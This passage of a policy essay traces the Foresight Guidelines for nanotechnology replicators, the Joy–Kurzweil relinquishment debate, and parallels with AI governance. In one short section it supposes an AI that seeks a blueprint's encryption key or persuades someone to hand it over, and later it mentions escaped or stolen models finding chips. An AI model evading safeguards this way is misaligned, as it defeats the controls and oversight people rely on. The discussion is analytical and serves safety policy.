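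The biologists' greatest advantage was probably that the NIH controlled their funding. Nanotechnology was publicly funded too, and eleven federal agencies reported spending about $1.1 billion on it in 2005. But the National Research Council explains that the programme linking them only coordinated research and gave out no grants, so Von Ehr would have had to persuade the agencies one by one. The agencies would also have had few projects to attach the pledge to, since the committee considered Drexler's kind of work outside mainstream science and engineering.

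The private companies that volunteered their DNA research plans for NIH review show that companies will sometimes do more than the law requires. But they were joining a system that the government had already set up and that universities had to use. MNT had no such system, so a willing company had nowhere to send its plans.

### Soft law or a treaty

Reynolds nevertheless made a good case for relying mainly on norms. He called the regulation of biotechnology the most successful example of technology control in the last century, and thought it was largely "soft law", meaning professional culture and expectations. People in a laboratory can notice misconduct that no government inspector would see. If they think a rule is morally binding, they will probably follow it even where the law can't reach, and their coworkers may pick up the habit. He suggested that similar norms explain why people wash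 their hair and mow their lawns. He also argued that strict regulation can defeat itself, citing workplace toxins, where the rules were so burdensome that regulators had dealt with only a handful of substances.

Reynolds was not a disinterested judge. He attended the Monterey workshop, which his article describes without mentioning that he was there, and he later edited version 4. His main example is also less soft than he suggests, because the NIH controlled funding. He conceded that norms were not sufficient by themselves and that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse. Norms are unlikely to prevent abuse by people who mean to do harm, because such people are unlikely to care what colleagues think.

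Jacobstein became more confident in soft law. In 2004 he wrote that it "may be, in some instances, as effective" as hard law at preventing unsafe practices, and by 2006 he had revised this to "at least as effective". Nothing in the record of the guidelines' adoption explains the change.

Rothblatt wanted a treaty. She thought the Guidelines were trying to be both specific and minimal, which she had found hard to do as a lawyer because rules get longer as they get more precise. She proposed three tests for technologies that might save some lives while endangering others: the technology should do the most for those who are worst off; everyone it might affect should consent, directly or through representatives; and the system should be able to pay for itself or audit compliance.

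Her proposed international body, IntelRep, would meet these tests by holding the exclusive worldwide right to make replicators. It would sell the products to its members and use the income to run competing laboratories. In return, members would let it monitor companies in their territory. She modelled it on Intelsat, the treaty organisation for communications satellites, and thought governments would join for a share of the profits.

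IntelRep would have had inspectors and a reason for governments to cooperate, both of which the Guidelines lacked. But the plan depends on replicators being very profitable, and Phoenix and Drexler had argued that manufacturers didn't need them. The plan would also put the organisation that made money from selling replicators in charge of policing them. Rothblatt (2009) later went back to the biologists' example and suggested adapting the Asilomar rules to the self-replicating machines that she thought people would need to colonise the galaxy.

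### Still no replicators to regulate

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) does not exist as of 2026. By 2004, scientists could place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, but nobody can build products of any size with that kind of control. Contrary Research, a venture firm's research publication, still discusses molecular manufacturing as hypothetical.

The rules for replicators have therefore never been tested in practice, because no developer has yet had to choose between following the central rule and building a machine that breaks it. The poor response to the Guidelines is evidence only about whether companies will sign such a code.

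## Kurzweil's use of the Guidelines and the comparison with AI

In October 2000, four months after Foresight published the Guidelines, Kurzweil cited them in a reply to Joy. He used them as an example of how people could limit a dangerous technology without giving it up, and they could serve as that example even if no one followed them.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and he gave Joy part of his forthcoming book on the subject. Joy thought the book understated the dangers. His main worry was that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves. He wrote that "one bot can become many", whereas a bomb goes off only once.

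He also expected these technologies to be much harder to keep from small groups than nuclear weapons had been. Bomb makers need rare materials, and for a time they needed closely guarded information. Someone who wanted to release a replicator would need only the knowledge, which anyone can copy. Joy's worry extended to AI. He thought computers would be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and that robots that made evolved copies of themselves would then be a small step away.

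Joy considered two other solutions. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might well take the problem with them. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself. He therefore argued for relinquishment, in which people would hold back the most dangerous technologies. This would mean "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

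Joy did not expect scientists to stop on their own. The physicists at Los Alamos had started work on the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, and they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, since the first test was close. So he wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but far larger, covering companies and computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists and engineers would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they suffered badly for it. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy.

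### Giving up the design and keeping the field

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often ended up defending him against people who thought such machines impossible. He objected to Joy's remedy, as he explained in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000).

Kurzweil starts from the fact that the same tools can do both good and harm. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments. A routine biotechnology laboratory would soon also be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. A government that banned the field to prevent such a pathogen would lose the treatments too.

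Kurzweil thought a broad ban would also fail. Nanotechnology was the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, and many separate projects were contributing to it. If governments banned it, the work would continue underground, unrestrained by ethics or regulation, and terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

Kurzweil therefore proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which developers would give up particular dangerous designs without abandoning the field. His first example was the Guidelines, which asked nanotechnologists to give up machines that could replicate in a natural environment. His second was a ban on replicators that carry their own codes for replication, which would still allow Merkle's broadcast architecture. He also called for regulation, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance.

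Kurzweil's idea of fine-grained relinquishment predates the published Guidelines. The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, credited him with it in May 2000, the month before Foresight released the Guidelines.

Kurzweil appears to contradict himself. To show how closely technology's benefits and dangers are connected, he quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had written that people can't get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good. Kurzweil thought this was largely right, though he disagreed with Kaczynski about whether technology was worth having. But the fine-grained relinquishment he supported is an attempt to get rid of a bad part and keep the rest.

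I think the best resolution is that the useful and dangerous parts are inseparable in a whole field but sometimes separable in a design. Chemistry, for example, is needed for both medicines and poisons. But a replicator that can live on seawater has little legitimate use, especially if Phoenix and Drexler were right that factories without replicators would work better. This makes the Guidelines an unusually favourable example of fine-grained relinquishment, which will be much harder wherever the dangerous feature is also the valuable one.

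Kurzweil and Joy agreed more than their public debates suggested. Kurzweil reported in 2005 that Joy had told him in a private e-mail that he had never meant to call for broad relinquishment. By then Joy was arguably closer to the Guidelines than Kurzweil was, since Joy suggested prohibiting self-replicating nanotechnology, which is roughly what the Guidelines did. Kurzweil thought this reasonable but wanted exceptions, because he believed that machines used for defense or sent to explore beyond the solar system would have to replicate.

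### Who is left after a ban

The Foresight Guidelines had made much the same argument as Kurzweil, warning that even a nearly perfect ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it.

This is a poor argument about accidents. Suppose that, without a ban, 10,000 groups would work on replicators, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous accident in any year. We should then expect ten disasters a year. A 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave one group. Even if that group were ten times as likely to have a disastrous accident, we should expect one disaster in a hundred years.

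The argument is much stronger if the remaining group wants to cause a disaster, because one group is then enough and nobody else will have learned how to stop it. The case against a ban therefore also assumes that the people who evade it will be especially dangerous, and that responsible developers would otherwise build defences that work.

Joy's best answer is the example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up developing without waiting for other countries to do the same. As Joy explained it, such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so by developing them the country would have done the hard work for its enemies. The same may be true of replicators. If the 0.01 per cent depend on copying what the other 99.99 per cent discover, a ban that stops the majority will also slow the evaders.

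The Extropy Institute took the opposite view, that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament". The history of biological weapons gives some support to both sides. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them but secretly went on engineering pathogens. However, that was a large state programme, while Joy feared technologies that a few people could use, for which violations of a ban would matter more.

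Joy also wrote that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that people have stopped. This creates a difficulty for Kurzweil. An inspector can find out fairly easily whether a company builds replicators at all, but finding out whether those replicators could ever function without their artificial vitamin is much harder. Fine-grained rules burden developers less than a broad ban does, but they are easier to break unnoticed.

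The Extropy Institute raised the simpler problem that less cautious developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment. It concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster to have the best defences.

### Defences modelled on antivirus software

Kurzweil thought defences were needed too, because he did not think the Guidelines would stop an attacker. The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) records his testimony to Congress in April 2003, in which he quoted four of the Guidelines' principles, including the central rule and the restriction on access. He said they were likely to prevent accidental releases, but that a sufficiently determined opponent could defeat every layer of protection.

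Kurzweil used the broadcast architecture as his example. A designer might give each machine too little memory to hold the full instructions, so that it could not pass them on to its copies. An attacker could add memory. The designer might then encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but people had already easily broken similar protections on music files. Kurzweil concluded that "any level of protection will only work to a certain level of sophistication", and that defenders would have to stay at least a step ahead.

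He cited computer viruses as evidence that they could do so. When viruses first appeared, some people predicted that they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. Viruses did become more sophisticated, but the networks survived because programmers kept producing new defences. In 2000 Kurzweil estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks, though he showed no calculation.

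Kurzweil thought his case was helped by the fact that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, though this is also an obvious objection to it. He argued that people release viruses more readily because the viruses are mostly harmless, and that others are fairly relaxed about defending against them for the same reason. He expected people to put far more effort into defending against something lethal.

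People would probably make the effort, but the main problem is that they couldn't safely learn from failures. Antivirus software improved because programmers could study each attack and learn from what went wrong. Kurzweil told Congress that these defences had grown through "incremental responses to each new challenge" and that nanotechnology's defences would develop in the same way. The owner of an infected computer can wipe it and start again, but nobody can do that with the biosphere. By 2005 Kurzweil accepted that people can't rely on trial and error when their survival is at stake.

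Speed is another difficulty. In a lecture that July, published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006), he said that programmers answered new computer viruses within hours or days. He then described the scenario he considered the real nightmare in nanotechnology. Replicators would first spread thinly through the biosphere, using too little carbon for anyone to notice. At a signal, they would all start copying themselves where they were and destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. A defence that took hours to design, as those against computer viruses did, would come too late.

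The defensive machines would therefore have to be in place beforehand. Freitas proposed a non-replicating system that would detect the attackers, choose an antidote and have factories make it in large quantities. Kurzweil thought this would work at first, but that more intelligent attackers would eventually require self-replicating defenders. He recognized that a self-replicating immune system spread throughout the world would look just like the first stage of the attack it was meant to prevent. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, since machines that defend the natural environment have to work there.

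Joy worried that such a system might turn on its makers. Kurzweil replied that human immune systems sometimes attack the body, but nobody would be better off without one. His comparison shows that the risk can be worth taking, but people did not have to build their own immune systems and get them right the first time.

The antivirus example also affected what Kurzweil said about regulation. In 2000 he had listed regulatory oversight among the necessary protections. In 2003 he pointed out that software defences had succeeded in an industry with no regulation and no certification of programmers. He contrasted this with medicine, where scientists working on defences against engineered diseases had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration and bioterrorists did not. He still wanted ethical and legal standards, and suggested spending 3 to 5 per cent of nanotechnology budgets on its ethical,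 legal and social effects, as the Human Genome Project had done. But his priority was now building defences quickly.

### When the machine is more intelligent than its designers

In his 2000 article, Kurzweil lists intelligent robots as the third of Joy's dangers, after engineered organisms and nanotechnology, and asks whether people could rely on such robots to stay friendly. But every design he proposes giving up is a kind of replicator, and he includes no AI equivalent of the rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

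In the 2005 lecture, Kurzweil explained why AI is different. His principle was that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. Nanotechnology could protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent technology could protect them from rogue nanotechnology. But if a rogue AI was already more intelligent than people, they would have nothing more intelligent to protect them from it. If such a system is bent on your destruction, he said, "there is really not much you can do about it".

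Kurzweil's only suggestion was that society hold to values such as openness and democracy, in the hope that the AI emerging from it would share them. He admitted that this was not foolproof.

The Guidelines are seriously limited as a model for AI because their safeguards work only against machines that are not trying to get round them. Encrypting a replicator's blueprint makes copying errors harmless because the errors are random. An intelligent system trying to change its own blueprint would look for the key or persuade someone to hand it over. The drafters knew that a clever human could defeat their safeguards, and an advanced AI might be able to do the same.

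Lewis came to a related conclusion in 2009 when discussing Kurzweil's view that a defensive immune system would need to replicate. He argued that the relevant question in that case is how the intelligence controlling the system behaves, and that concentrating on "low-level controls on the replication machinery" distracts people from it. He did not say whether he meant human or machine intelligence, but the objection applies to both. For example, one cannot tell from a replicator's vitamin requirement what the person supplying the vitamin intends to do.

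The objection is a little too strong, because low-level controls can still limit the damage when the intelligence in charge makes a mistake. Whatever its aims, an AI can do less harm without internet access than with it. But such controls can't replace knowing its aims.

### Asilomar as the precedent for AI

Kurzweil used the Guidelines to illustrate what to give up, and he could not point to any results from them, but he cited the biologists' Asilomar rules as evidence that voluntary restraint can succeed. In the 2005 lecture he said that the Asilomar rules had worked "reasonably well", but that terrorists would obviously not follow them.

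When Kurzweil wrote about AI in *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 essay for *Time*, he cited the Asilomar guidelines rather than Foresight's. He wrote that the biologists' guidelines had worked very well, with no significant problems in 39 years, and offered them as a reason to think people could keep AI safe. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is partly due to the organisms being less dangerous than people had feared.

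AI researchers made the same connection when they chose to meet at Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a conference there that produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles*. One principle, close to Foresight's subject, calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. But the principles do not mention the Guidelines, and the resemblance is not evidence that the Guidelines influenced them.

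### What AI companies do now

Lewis predicted that people would not seriously discuss rules for replicators until most of them agreed that the technology was at least very likely to develop soon. AI passed that point some time ago, and its developers now write rules for systems they are building. The similarities described below between these rules and the Guidelines are inferences and do not show that one influenced the other.

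Some AI developers have begun using safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case serves a similar purpose to Jacobstein's scorecards but is much more demanding, since a developer has to give reasons and evidence instead of a number from 0 to 5.

Foresight's demand that replicators be harmless even if they escape is harder to apply to AI. Large models need specialised computer chips that do not occur in nature, a rough equivalent of the artificial vitamin that a replicator would depend on. But companies sell and rent out these chips all over the world, so an escaped or stolen model could find a supply.

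The Guidelines' rule that developers should share their capability only with responsible people looks even harder to apply to AI. An AI company can do something similar by keeping a model on its own computers and selling access to it. But anyone who downloads an open model has all of it and can alter it. If every company with a closed model refused to deal with a developer, that developer could use an open model instead.

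Companies have not been very good at showing that they protect the models they do keep closed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On the promise to secure model weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they did not describe in public, but outsiders had little way to check.

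California has since given some promises of this kind legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers, so they should not have to suffer the serious personal harm that Joy expected whistleblowers to face. It lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the standards to the company, which can make compliance easier by promising less.
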